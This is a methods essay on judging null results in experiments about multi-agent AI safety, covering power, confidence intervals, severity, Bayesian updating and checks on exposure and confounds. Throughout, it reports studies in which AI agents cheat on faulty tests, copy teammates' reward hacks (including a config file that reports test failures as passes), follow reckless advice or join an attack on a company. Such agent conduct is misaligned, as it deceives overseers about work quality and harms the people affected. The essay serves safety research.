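# How to judge null results in experiments on multi-agent AI safety

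## What a null result in a multi-agent experiment is

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, picks an action (editing a file, running a program, sending a message), sees the result and picks again. A multi-agent system is a set of such agents that can affect one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent by its model, its role, its tools, the other agents it can reach and the tasks it starts with. Each of its agents keeps its own conversation history, so information passes between them only through messages or shared files, which experimenters can allow, block or alter.

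Developers have mostly tested the safety of models one agent at a time. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents did better than a single agent on the business side of a task and worse on the ethical side. Other researchers have looked for related effects, such as agents copying each other's cheating or acting on each other's bad advice, with results ranging from large effects to none. A result is null when an experiment doesn't find the effect it was designed to detect, and it can be hard to interpret. In February 2026, for example, Failure-First, a research programme on how AI systems fail, posted safety arguments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The posts drew almost no response, and the researchers could not tell whether the agents were incapable of engaging or the site discouraged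 it.

### What the experiments compare

In a controlled experiment, the researcher sets up two or more conditions, called arms, that differ in one chosen respect and otherwise match as closely as possible. Each arm contains several runs. A run is one complete, separately started execution of a group of interacting agents.

Many of these experiments compare one agent with a team. Srinivasan and colleagues asked either a lone agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to balance the share of cases caught against the cost of treatment. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. These comparisons change more than the number of agents, because a team also divides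 the labour and the information.

A narrower design delivers a message in one arm and withholds it in another. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) had upstream agents write their advice once and kept it fixed. The last agent, which had to act, then received either the real advice, a neutral text in the same format, or nothing. On tasks that this agent could complete safely without help, teams of four broke the policy in 21.4% of cases with the real advice, 5.0% with the neutral text and 1.0% with no message.

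Other experiments vary the size of the group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that built a computer game together. With two older models, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the swarm grew.

### One small experiment and its statistics

Suppose researchers want to know whether agents break a rule more often after seeing a teammate break it. An agent gets a programming task and an instruction not to cheat on the tests that check its code. Before submitting, it can open a shared file that holds a teammate's earlier work. In the control arm the teammate's code is honest. In the exposed arm the teammate has rigged the code to pass a test. The researchers start 10 runs in each arm, with one watching agent per run, and count the runs in which that agent breaks the rule. They get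 1 of 10 in the control arm and 3 of 10 in the exposed arm. (The experiment is invented.)

The effect size here is 20 percentage points, the difference between the two rates (30% and 10%). "Three times as often" is also true but hides how few runs are involved.

The null hypothesis is usually that the treatment makes no difference, in this case that seeing the teammate cheat changes nothing. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from what that hypothesis predicts as the one observed, if the hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test were true. For small counts, Fisher's exact test calculates it by counting the possible outcomes. Four of the 20 runs contained a violation, and there are 4,845 ways to choose which four. In 2,025 of them, or 42%, the violations split evenly, two to an arm. Every other split is at least as lopsided as the observed 1 against 3, so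 p = 0.58. That is far from statistically significant, which by convention requires a p-value of 0.05 or less.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of these statistics, and several apply here. A p-value of 0.58 does not mean a 58% chance that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is true. The data also do not favour "no effect" over the alternatives, since the effect that fits them best is the observed one, 20 points.

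A 95% confidence interval shows this. Greenland and colleagues explain it as the range of effect sizes that would each give p above 0.05 if tested against the data. Across many valid studies, 95% of these intervals contain the true effect. If rule-breaking occurs in 1 of 10 cases without exposure and 3 of 10 with it, a standard method gives an interval for the difference from about −16 to +51 percentage points. So the data are compatible with exposure making agents somewhat more careful, having no effect, or making rule-breaking routine instead of rare.

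If exposure raises rule-breaking and the experiment fails to detect it, the result is a false negative, or Type II error. How often that happens depends on the experiment's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. Ten runs per arm can be enough to detect a large effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran a real counterpart of the invented experiment, using coding problems with a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had only honest work in the record. With ten runs per arm, an experiment would almost always detect a gap of 90 points but would usually miss a gap of 20 points.

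Researchers often skip this step. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) coded 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, while 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. Reporting estimates with intervals helps somewhat. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, readers then make fewer definitive statements about whether an effect is present, though many still overstate how certain the interval is.

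### Three forms of null

The invented result is a non-significant difference, the most familiar form of null result. A real one of the same size appears in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), where agents planned routes for nine robots. The team reached the target in 20 of 20 runs and the single agent in 16 of 20, a difference of 20 percentage points with p = 0.11, so this count alone would have given a null result. But the target was a cut-off on a graded score, the final loss, and on that score the team did better than the single agent with p below 0.001.

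A null result can also be a count of zero. Vaid found that none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated when the shared record was empty. That zero is still an estimate, and the true rate could be higher. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of cheating, there would be about a one in five chance that none of the 155 cheated. With ten runs and a true rate of 10%, the chance of seeing no cases is about one in three. Zhu likewise notes that the underlying risk need not be zero in a condition with no violations in 240 trials.

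A pooled average near zero is the easiest form of null result to miss. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They multiplied all the penalties by a constant, which should change nothing according to classical game theory. Cooperation still shifted, often in opposite directions in different models, so the average across models did not describe any of them.

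Zhu's data show how close such cancelling can come to hiding a safety effect. Where the upstream advice was to check the prerequisites first, the real message led to 0 violations in 713 cases, against 39 with neutral text. Where the advice was to go ahead at once, it led to 218 violations in 219 cases, against 21. Nearly a quarter of the advice was of the reckless sort, so the overall effect was a clear increase. Had the share been about 6%, the two effects would have balanced and the average would have been zero, in an experiment where messages were changing behaviour all the time. (Zhu sorted the advice after the fact, so the 6% is an illustration and no more.)

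Researchers can also see cancelling effects where there may be none. When Zhu changed only the label naming the sender, 60 of 959 actions changed, but violations moved by 0.5 points. Rerunning unchanged prompts also altered the action in 14 of 192 cases, so many of those 60 changes could be ordinary randomness in the model.

### What could lie behind 1 of 10 and 3 of 10

At least six explanations fit the invented result.

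- There is no effect anywhere. Seeing a teammate cheat never changes what an agent does, and the difference between 1 and 3 is chance.
- There is no effect under these conditions, but there is one elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more. Conditions include the task as well: Mythos Preview, with its 59-point gap on sepsis, had a gap of only 3 points when Srinivasan and colleagues asked for a news recommender.
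- The agents were not exposed. The teammate's code sat in a file that the watching agent could open, and perhaps it never did. In a follow-up by Zhu, real messages raised violations by 0.0 points with Claude Sonnet 5, but none of that model's 240 upstream messages recommended going ahead at once. The dangerous advice never arrived.
- The outcome measure did not register the effect. A script that looks only for edited test files will miss an agent that writes the expected answer straight into its code. Or every outcome may sit at one end of the scale. Anthropic found that three ways of organising its game-building swarms made little difference, but all the games were bad, which left little room for one way to look worse.
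- There were too few independent observations. Agents that interact influence each other, so Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, count each run once, however many agents it contains. One of their side experiments had three runs per arm. Six runs divide into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value their test can give is 2 in 20, or 0.10. No result, however extreme, could have been significant.
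- Opposite effects cancelled. Some agents copied the cheat, while others took it as a warning and grew more careful.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a shorter list for science in general: a non-significant result may be a true null, a real effect in an underpowered study, or something ambiguous. Multi-agent experiments need the longer list because more can go wrong between the treatment and the count. An agent has to receive a message, take it in and act on it, and then the researcher's measure has to record the action. Several of the explanations can be true at once, and the two counts alone are not enough to tell them apart.

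### Nulls about harms and nulls about remedies

A harm null is a failure to find that interaction makes agents less safe. It affects the decision whether to use a team of agents with the same tests and safeguards as a single agent. A remedy null is a failure to find that a safeguard helps, and it affects whether to keep the safeguard, drop it or look for another. One programme can produce both kinds. Failure-First's *A Natural Laboratory* describes a plan to test whether contact between agents weakens their constraints and whether shared safety knowledge protects them.

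Wrongly accepting a null result for harm means leaving out protection that the system needed. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how OpenAI agents attacking the company Hugging Face gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. He adds that it is not yet clear how strongly this behavior spreads, since the agents who found the others' message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. He also argues that current evaluations fail to measure how agents tend to behave in groups. If he is right, it could be a long time before other tests revealed the mistake.

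The usual error with remedies is to generalise from one version that failed. Vaid put a note from an honest agent in the shared record, above that agent's code, and copying barely changed, at 78 of 84 agents compared with 81 of 84 without the note. This does not show that warnings fail in general. In another experiment, where the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. Timing mattered a great deal. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it carried no label.

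In a less clear-cut case, Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies for the gap between teams and single agents, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up. They conclude that peer review and group chat do not reliably close the gap. Appointing a safety lead and writing a shared safety specification, used together, came closest. But in their analysis of the sepsis task, group chat had an estimated gain of 12.5 points, against 26.4 for the safety lead alone. The gain from group chat was not statistically significant, so it is fair to call group chat unreliable, but the result does not justify calling it useless.

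*Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* points out that withholding judgement also has a downside: if a treatment really does nothing, researchers who properly decline to conclude so may waste time and money looking for its effect. For a safety team, wrongly concluding that there is no effect is often worse. A team that wrongly gives up on a remedy loses a useful tool but still knows that the problem needs one, whereas a team that wrongly concludes that a harm is absent has no reason to look for a remedy.

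## How far a null result should change one's mind

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) objects to doctors calling a clinical trial "negative" when it has only failed to find a significant difference. One of its examples is a trial that compared a drug with an injection treatment for bleeding veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the two treatments were equally effective.

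*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses a hearing in February 1942 at which Earl Warren, later US Chief Justice, called the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans an ominous sign, since they might be saving themselves for one coordinated attack. Yudkowsky objects that the probability someone gives a hypothesis before looking is a weighted average of the probabilities they would give it after each thing they might see. So if an act of sabotage would make a secret organisation more probable, a lack of sabotage must make it less probable.

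The two sides agree on the separate question of how much less. Yudkowsky adds that an absence of signs is strong evidence against a cause only if the cause would probably have left them. The general rule, which philosophers call the law of likelihood, is that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For a null result, one of those probabilities is the chance of a null if the effect exists, which is 1 minus the power. The other is the chance of a null if there is no effect, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate and so usually 95%. In the trial with 100 patients, both were about 95%, so the null result provided almost no evidence either way.

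### Working from even odds

Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that agents copy a teammate's cheating, and they test this with an experiment that has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. In 200 such experiments, the effect would exist in 100, and 20 of those would give a null result. The effect would be absent in the other 100, and 95 of those would give a null result. So 20 of the 115 null results would come from experiments where the effect exists, and a null result should lower the researchers' probability from 50% to 17%. With 20% power, 80 of 175 null results would come from experiments where the effect exists, and the probability should fall only to 46%.

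| Power | Chance of a null if the effect exists | Chance of a null if it does not | Probability of the effect after a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 80% | 95% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 0.34 |
| 80% | 20% | 95% | 0.17 |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.05 |

The conclusion also depends on how likely the effect seemed before the experiment. At 80% power, a null result divides the odds of the effect by 4.75, and people who disagree about the starting probability can still agree on that figure. Someone who began at 90%, perhaps because Vaid had already found copying in a similar set-up, would end at 65% and could reasonably still believe in the effect.

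One reader replied to Yudkowsky that Warren's hypothesis was really several hypotheses, and that a lack of sabotage does favour a disciplined organisation over a disorganised one. Similarly, a null result can make hidden copying by AI agents more probable, though it can't make copying as a whole more probable. Suppose that the 50% for copying splits equally between agents that copy openly and agents that copy only in ways the researchers' script can't catch. The experiment has 80% power to detect open copying and flags hidden copying no more often than it gives false alarms. After a null, the probability of open copying falls from 0.25 to 0.07 and that of hidden copying rises from 0.25 to 0.31, so the total falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

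### Why "the effect" needs a size

Because power depends on the size of the effect, the calculation above means nothing until someone says how large "the effect" is.

Suppose that agents in the invented experiment, which has ten runs per arm, break the rule in 10% of runs when they have not seen a teammate cheat. If seeing it raises the rate to 80%, Fisher's exact test gives a significant result about 84% of the time, and a null lowers the probability of that effect from 0.5 to 0.14. If seeing it raises the rate to 40%, the test gives a significant result about 15% of the time, and a null lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.46. (The test is conservative with counts this small, so its false-positive rate here is about 0.1% instead of 5%.) The same null is good evidence against a 70-point effect but almost no evidence against a 30-point one, which most developers would still want to know about.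 No null can be strong evidence against "some effect, however small", because power shrinks to the false-positive rate as the effect shrinks to zero.

Reporting only that a result was null also discards information. The invented counts were 1 of 10 and 3 of 10. These counts are at least 1.5 times as probable if the true rates are 10% and 40% as they are if both arms share one rate, whatever that rate is. Non-significance alone lowered the probability of this 30-point effect from 0.50 to 0.46, but the exact counts raise it from 0.50 to at least 0.61.

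A null result from a high-powered test can still fit the alternative better than the null hypothesis, as the statistician Sander Greenland pointed out in 2012. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives an example in her book chapter *How Not to Corrupt Power* (2018). A test checks whether the average temperature of some water exceeds 150 degrees. It has 84% power to detect an average of 153, and a sample average has to reach about 152 to be significant. A sample average of 151.8 is therefore not significant, yet it is closer to 153 than to 150. The calculation from power alone suits a paper that reports only "no significant difference", but the counts are better evidence when the paper gives them.

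### Severity

Mayo's approach does not assign probabilities to hypotheses. Under the minimum requirement in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019), a claim has not passed a severe test if researchers did little or nothing that would have refuted it. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) states this as two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree less well with the claim.

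A claim that the effect is smaller than some stated size can meet the second condition, but a claim that there is no effect can't, because a tiny effect would produce almost the same data as none. Mayo and Spanos illustrate this with a character called Ms Rosy. A test checks whether an average exceeds 12, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.2, and the result is significant above 12.4. The sample average is 12.3, a null result, and Ms Rosy concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. But if it were 12.1, the sample average would exceed 12.3 only 16% of the time, so her claim passes with a severity of only 0.16. The claim that the true average is at most 12.63 passes with a severity of 0.95, and the claim that it is at most 13 passes with a severity above 0.999.

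The invented experiment works the same way. If the control rate is 10%, the claim that exposure raises the rate of rule-breaking by less than 60 percentage points passes with a severity of about 0.97. The claim that it raises the rate by less than 20 points has a severity of about 0.38, which is poor.

Severity resembles power but is calculated from the observed result instead of the significance cut-off. In the Rosy example, the power to detect a true average of 12.2 is 17%, so a null result alone is weak evidence against 12.2. But a sample average of 11.8 would be strong evidence against it, because 98% of samples would have a higher average if the true average were 12.2.

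Severity also depends on how the researchers arrived at their result. Suppose a team tries four ways of scoring rule-breaking and reports only the one that shows no difference. The team would probably have found a reassuring result to report even if agents do copy each other, so the claim of a small effect has not passed a severe test. Mayo (2025) makes a related objection to Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses and so stay the same whatever rule the researchers used to stop collecting data. Someone comparing likelihoods can account for selective reporting by asking how probable the report was, instead of how probable the data were, but only if they know about the other three scoring methods.

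The philosopher Glymour points out in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* that the power to detect any fixed effect approaches 100% as a sample grows, but severity doesn't converge in this way. If the true effect is exactly as large as the limit in the claim, the severity score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whether there are 20 runs or 20,000. Anyone who accepts every claim that scores above 0.95 will therefore accept such a claim 5% of the time, however much data they collect. Glymour would raise the threshold as the sample grows. This is a problem for using severity as a decision rule, but less of a problem for using it to interpret a single null result, because a larger sample still lets researchers rule out smaller effects.

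### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a null result, reviewers sometimes ask how much power the experiment had. Common statistics packages report observed power, which is the power to detect an effect exactly as large as the one in the data. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, listed 19 journals with articles that recommended power calculations after the experiment. They also proved that observed power is just the p-value in another form. In a simple one-sided test at the 5% level, it depends only on the p-value, so a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, 0.08 gives 40%, and 0.30 gives 13%.

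In the invented experiment, the observed effect was 20 points, and the power to detect an effect of that size is about 6%. We learn nothing new about the design from this figure, because power calculated from the observed effect is bound to be low when p = 0.58. The 30- and 70-point effects used earlier don't have this problem, because they came from outside the data.

Observed power can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. Higher observed power means a lower p-value, so the data fit "no effect" less well. Yet advocates of observed power treat a null result with higher observed power as better evidence that there is no effect. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

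They also argue against using power to interpret a null result when the effect size was chosen because it matters, though they accept a few narrow uses of power in data analysis, such as checking whether several experiments were similar apart from their sample sizes. In one of their examples, the estimate is 1.4 with a standard error of 1. The test had 95% power to detect an effect of 3.29, which suggests that the true effect is smaller than that. But the upper 95% confidence limit from the same data is 3.04, which is a tighter bound, so they see no need for the power calculation. Mayo calls observed power "shpower" to distinguish it from ordinary power, which she defends. She argues that a null result is evidence that the effect is smaller than a size the test had high power to detect, though not that it is zero.

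The two sides hardly differ on the numbers, since Mayo agrees that using the actual result gives a tighter bound. A reader who has the confidence interval should use it, and fall back on power at a meaningful effect size if the paper doesn't report an interval.

### The experiment's own assumptions

These calculations assume that the experiment worked. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a hypothesis makes predictions only when combined with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure alone does not show which. In the invented experiment, these assumptions include that the agent opened the shared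 file, that it could recognise the teammate's code as a cheat, and that the script counted every kind of rule-breaking.

Suppose an experiment has a 30% chance of a fault that guarantees a null whether or not the effect exists, and that without the fault it has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The chance of a null is then 44% if the effect exists and 96.5% if it doesn't. If the effect was initially 50% likely to exist, a null lowers that probability to 31%, compared with 17% if there were no chance of a fault. The null also raises the probability of the fault from 30% to 43%.

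Blaming an assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

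Both excuses were reasonable when astronomers first made them, and both could be checked by looking for a planet. An excuse for a null result should also be reasonable and checkable. "The agent never opened the file" is a good excuse because it can be checked in the logs, regardless of the rate of rule-breaking. A positive control, a condition in which the effect is known to occur, can test several assumptions at once.

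Psychologists have debated this question for failed replications, which are null results where an earlier team had found an effect. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, list possible explanations, such as that one of the laboratories made a mistake, an assistant wrote down the wrong number, or the effect appears only under conditions that nobody has identified yet. They conclude that no replication is decisive but that it can still be informative. In safety research, someone who believes a harm is real will search hard for faults after a null result, while a company that hoped for the null has little reason to search. It helps if they decide which checks to run before they see the result.

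### How nulls add up

A null result from one experiment with 50% power is weak evidence against an effect, but null results from several can be strong evidence. If two such experiments are independent, the chance that both miss a real effect is 25%, and the chance that both come out null when there is no effect is about 90%. Two null results would therefore lower the probability of a real effect from 50% to about 22%.

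Counting nulls is a bad way to combine them, though. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in patients who had had a heart attack. Only five trials found a significant effect, yet all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. If each trial had 20% power, each null multiplies the odds of an effect by 0.84, and each significant result multiplies them by 4. The 19 nulls and five significant results together then raise the odds about 39-fold, provided that no other trials went unreported. Altman and Bland blame the lack of significance in most of the trials for a long delay before doctors appreciated streptokinase's value.

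The other danger is that the experiments share a fault. For example, two teams may use the same scoring script, which may miss the kind of cheating their agents do. If there is a 30% chance of a shared fault, and it again guarantees a null, the chance of two nulls is 47.5% when the effect exists and 93% when it does not. After two nulls, the probability that the effect exists is then 0.34 instead of 0.22.

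| Nulls in a row, each at 50% power | Probability of the effect, independent experiments | Probability of the effect, 30% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.29 |

If the experiments might share a fault, the probability never falls below about 0.28, and after six nulls it slowly starts to rise again. A working experiment should give an occasional false alarm even where there is no effect, so a long run of nulls suggests a fault. After five nulls, the shared fault is already slightly more likely than not.

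This dependence is easy to overlook if one updates on each null as if it were the first. Earp and Trafimow give a formula for updating on a series of failed replications, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reproducibility of Scientific Results* corrects it so that the probability after the latest failure takes all the earlier ones into account. In the example above, if the effect exists and the first experiment has missed it, the second has a 73% chance of missing it too, compared with 50% if the experiments were independent.

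After two nulls, a third from the same apparatus would lower the probability of the effect from 0.34 to 0.30. If the team instead checks the scoring script and cuts the chance of the shared fault from 30% to 5%, the probability falls to 0.24 without another run, which is lower than any number of repeats could bring it. A null from a new experiment with different agents, tasks and scoring would also do more than a repeat, lowering the probability from 0.34 to 0.26 even if that experiment had its own separate 30% chance of a fault.

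## Checking that the agents were exposed and could have responded

Some of the faults that can guarantee a null result leave traces in an experiment's logs, so researchers can look for them before doing any statistics. They need to know whether the message reached the agent, whether the agent read it, whether it could have acted on it, and whether the comparison arm differed only in the message. Checking in that order saves work, because an agent that never received a message can't have read or ignored it.

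### Delivery and reading

The harness is the program that passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model picks. If the harness puts a teammate's message directly into the agent's prompt, searching the saved prompts shows whether the message arrived. Long runs need more care because many harnesses cut or summarise the older parts of a conversation to save space, so a message from the first hour may be gone by the third.

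Agents may never read a message that is delivered in a file. Vaid put the teammates' submissions in a file in each agent's working directory, and the agent had to open the file with a tool. A log of tool calls shows whether it did. A large effect is also evidence that agents read the file. In one arm all 84 agents cheated, which would be very unlikely if many of them hadn't opened it. A null result provides no such evidence, so the log matters most when there is no effect.

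An agent can also open a file without taking in what it shows. Researchers can check for this by asking the agent what its teammate did. They should ask in a copy of the conversation, made after the agent has submitted its work, because asking earlier would draw attention to the teammate's cheating and become part of the treatment. A wrong answer is good evidence that the exposure failed, but a right answer is weaker evidence that it worked, because the agent may retrieve information when asked that it didn't consider when it acted.

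### How non-exposure dilutes an effect

Suppose that in the invented experiment, agents break the rule 10% of the time if they haven't read the teammate's cheat and 40% of the time if they have. If every agent in the exposed arm opens the file, the arms differ by 30 percentage points. If only 40% open it, the exposed arm's rate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%, and the arms differ by 12 points.

The 12 points are the effect of assignment (putting an agent in the arm where the cheat is available), and the 30 points are the effect of exposure (the agent reading the cheat). The effect of assignment equals the effect of exposure multiplied by the share of agents that the assignment exposed.

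| Share of the exposed arm that opens the file | Rule-breaking in the exposed arm | Effect of assignment | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 30 points | about 32 |
| 70% | 31% | 21 points | about 57 |
| 40% | 22% | 12 points | about 145 |
| 10% | 13% | 3 points | about 1,770 |

As the share of agents that read the file falls, the number of runs needed rises much faster, because it is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference to be detected. An experiment that is large enough if every agent reads the file can be far too small if only one in ten does.

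Which effect matters depends on how a company will deploy its agents. If they will have the same files and reading habits as in the experiment, the effect of assignment predicts what the company will see. If its harness will paste teammates' work into every prompt, the company needs the effect of exposure.

Researchers can estimate the effect of exposure by dividing the effect of assignment by the share of agents that were exposed. Say that 5 of 50 agents break the rule in the control arm and 11 of 50 do in the exposed arm, where only 20 of the 50 opened the file. The effect of assignment is 12 percentage points, so the estimated effect of exposure is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 points. The confidence interval widens by the same factor. It runs from about −2 to +26 points before the division and from about −5 to +65 after it. Dividing therefore corrects the size of the estimate, but the interval still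 includes zero. The method also assumes that the arm had no effect on agents that didn't open the file, which would be false if the file's name alone revealed the trick.

Comparing the agents that opened the file with those that didn't can be misleading, because the agents chose whether to open it. Suppose only careful agents open the file. Without the cheat, 4% of them would break the rule, compared with 14% of the others. If reading the cheat adds 10 points, both groups break the rule 14% of the time, and the comparison shows no difference despite the effect. Comparing all the agents in each arm avoids this problem, because they were assigned to arms at random.

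Exposure in the control arm also dilutes the effect. In one of Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. If they cheated independently, an agent in a team of four would have only about a 30% chance of having three honest teammates, and in a team of 16 almost every agent would have a teammate who cheated. Vaid avoided this problem in later experiments by planting a fixed record in each arm instead of letting live teammates write it.

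### Whether the agents could have acted

An agent that reads a message may still be unable to respond to it. A positive control, in which the message should have an obvious effect, tests for this.

In Zhu's SwarmSafe-Delta experiment, which used fixed advice from upstream agents, the last agent in the team picked one of three scripts: check a prerequisite and then carry out the operation, carry it out directly, or do nothing. Zhu ran the chosen script in two versions of the task, one where the prerequisite held and one where it didn't. Carrying out the operation when the prerequisite didn't hold counted as a violation.

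On most tasks the agent had everything it needed to act safely. On a second set, only the upstream message gave the route for looking up the prerequisite. Agents completed these tasks safely in 88.7% of cases with the real message, 22.1% with the neutral text and 14.6% with no message. When Zhu sent a wrong route, they succeeded in 1 of 240 cases. So the messages arrived, the agents used them, and the scoring registered the result. If the advice had made no difference on the ordinary tasks, a broken channel would have been an unlikely explanation.

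The positive control's 240 cases come from only 12 tasks, so they provide much less evidence than 240 independent cases would, though dropping any one task barely changed the result. The effect was also large, at 74 points, and an experiment that detects an effect of that size can still miss one of five points. A positive control is most informative about a null result when its effect is about as small as the one the researchers worry about.

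It is harder to tell whether an agent could have responded when the response takes skill, such as cheating on a test. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning until they cheated, then gave the small models' code to 14 other models as examples. One of the cheats was a configuration file that makes the testing program report failures as passes. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were given five examples of this cheat, about 73% of their submissions contained a confirmed cheat. The rate was 0.2% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Llama 3.3 70B.

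Hu and colleagues caution that low copying can reflect difficulty in recognising the cheat or carrying it out, rather than good behaviour. Their other experiments suggest that this concern is justified. When the same cheating model supplied a written plan instead of code, Llama produced a cheat on 16% of problems in a single attempt, and on 41% when planner and coder could both revise their work. With an honest planner, it produced none. Llama was therefore able and willing to carry out the cheat, so its zero copying rate shows only that it did not pick up the cheat from examples.

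An experiment that stops at the first submission can miss an effect because the agents may have had little reason to cheat yet. Hu and colleagues let agents whose first submission had failed see the failure report and try again. GPT-5.5, which had little reason to cheat before it failed, then cheated at least once in 14.5% of these cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten. In Vaid's tasks, agents have a reason to cheat from the start, since no correct solution passes the faulty test.

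Skill can even reduce exposure, because agents that solve more tasks honestly pass on a smaller share of cheats. Hu and colleagues also ran chains, in which each agent gets examples from the agent before it. Suppose a small share *x* of the passing solutions that one agent hands on are cheats. If the next agent sees *k* examples, the chance that one of them is a cheat is about *kx*. Suppose also that a single cheating example leads this agent to cheat with probability θ, and that it solves the task honestly with probability *u* when it sees no cheats. The share of cheats among its own passing solutions is then about *x* × *kθ*/*u*, so cheating spreads if *kθ*/*u* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

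With five examples and a θ of 10%, the factor is 0.6 if agents solve 80% of the tasks honestly and 1.7 if they solve 30%. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but on easy tasks honest solutions displace the cheats, so later agents rarely see one. A null result at the end of such a chain is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would react if it did see a cheat.

### Whether the arms differed in one thing only

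Zhu froze the upstream advice because agents writing new advice for each arm would word it differently, which would make it impossible to separate the effect of receiving a message from the effect of its wording. The neutral text is a placebo that measures the effect of receiving any message. Violations on the ordinary tasks rose from 1.0% with no message to 5.0% with the placebo and 21.4% with the real advice. So receiving a message accounts for about 4 of the 20 points, and the content of the advice accounts for the other 16 or so.

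The gap between the placebo and silence exists partly because agents without advice often failed to do the job, and an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. In the version of the task where the prerequisite held, agents succeeded in 55.9% of cases without advice, 65.9% with the placebo and 96.5% with the real message. Inaction may also explain a null result in Zhu that would otherwise be solid evidence that dividing work into roles does no harm by itself. Teams whose messages Zhu withheld had nearly the same violation rate as a single agent with a matched budget, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.8 to +1.3 points. But the single agent succeeded at 93% of the permitted tasks and the silent teams at only 56%, so the teams may have avoided violations because they often did nothing.

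An extra sentence in one arm's instructions can change agents' behavior as much as a message can. In Vaid's experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. The team instructions included an extra sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Because the team had produced nothing yet, a reader who overlooked that sentence could attribute the difference to team membership alone. When Vaid gave the sentence to single agents in a further experiment, 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 cheated.

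The sentence had created an effect that wasn't there, but it could just as easily have hidden a real one. If Vaid had put it only in the single agents' instructions, teams would have looked about 38 points safer than agents working alone, and that difference could have hidden an ordinary harm from teamwork.

A harmless comparison is hard to choose, because even a record of honest work can prompt cheating. When Vaid showed agents a record of six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The agents apparently learned from these failures that honest work wouldn't pass. Using that record as the control for a record with a cheat in it would make the effect of seeing a cheat look smaller than it is.

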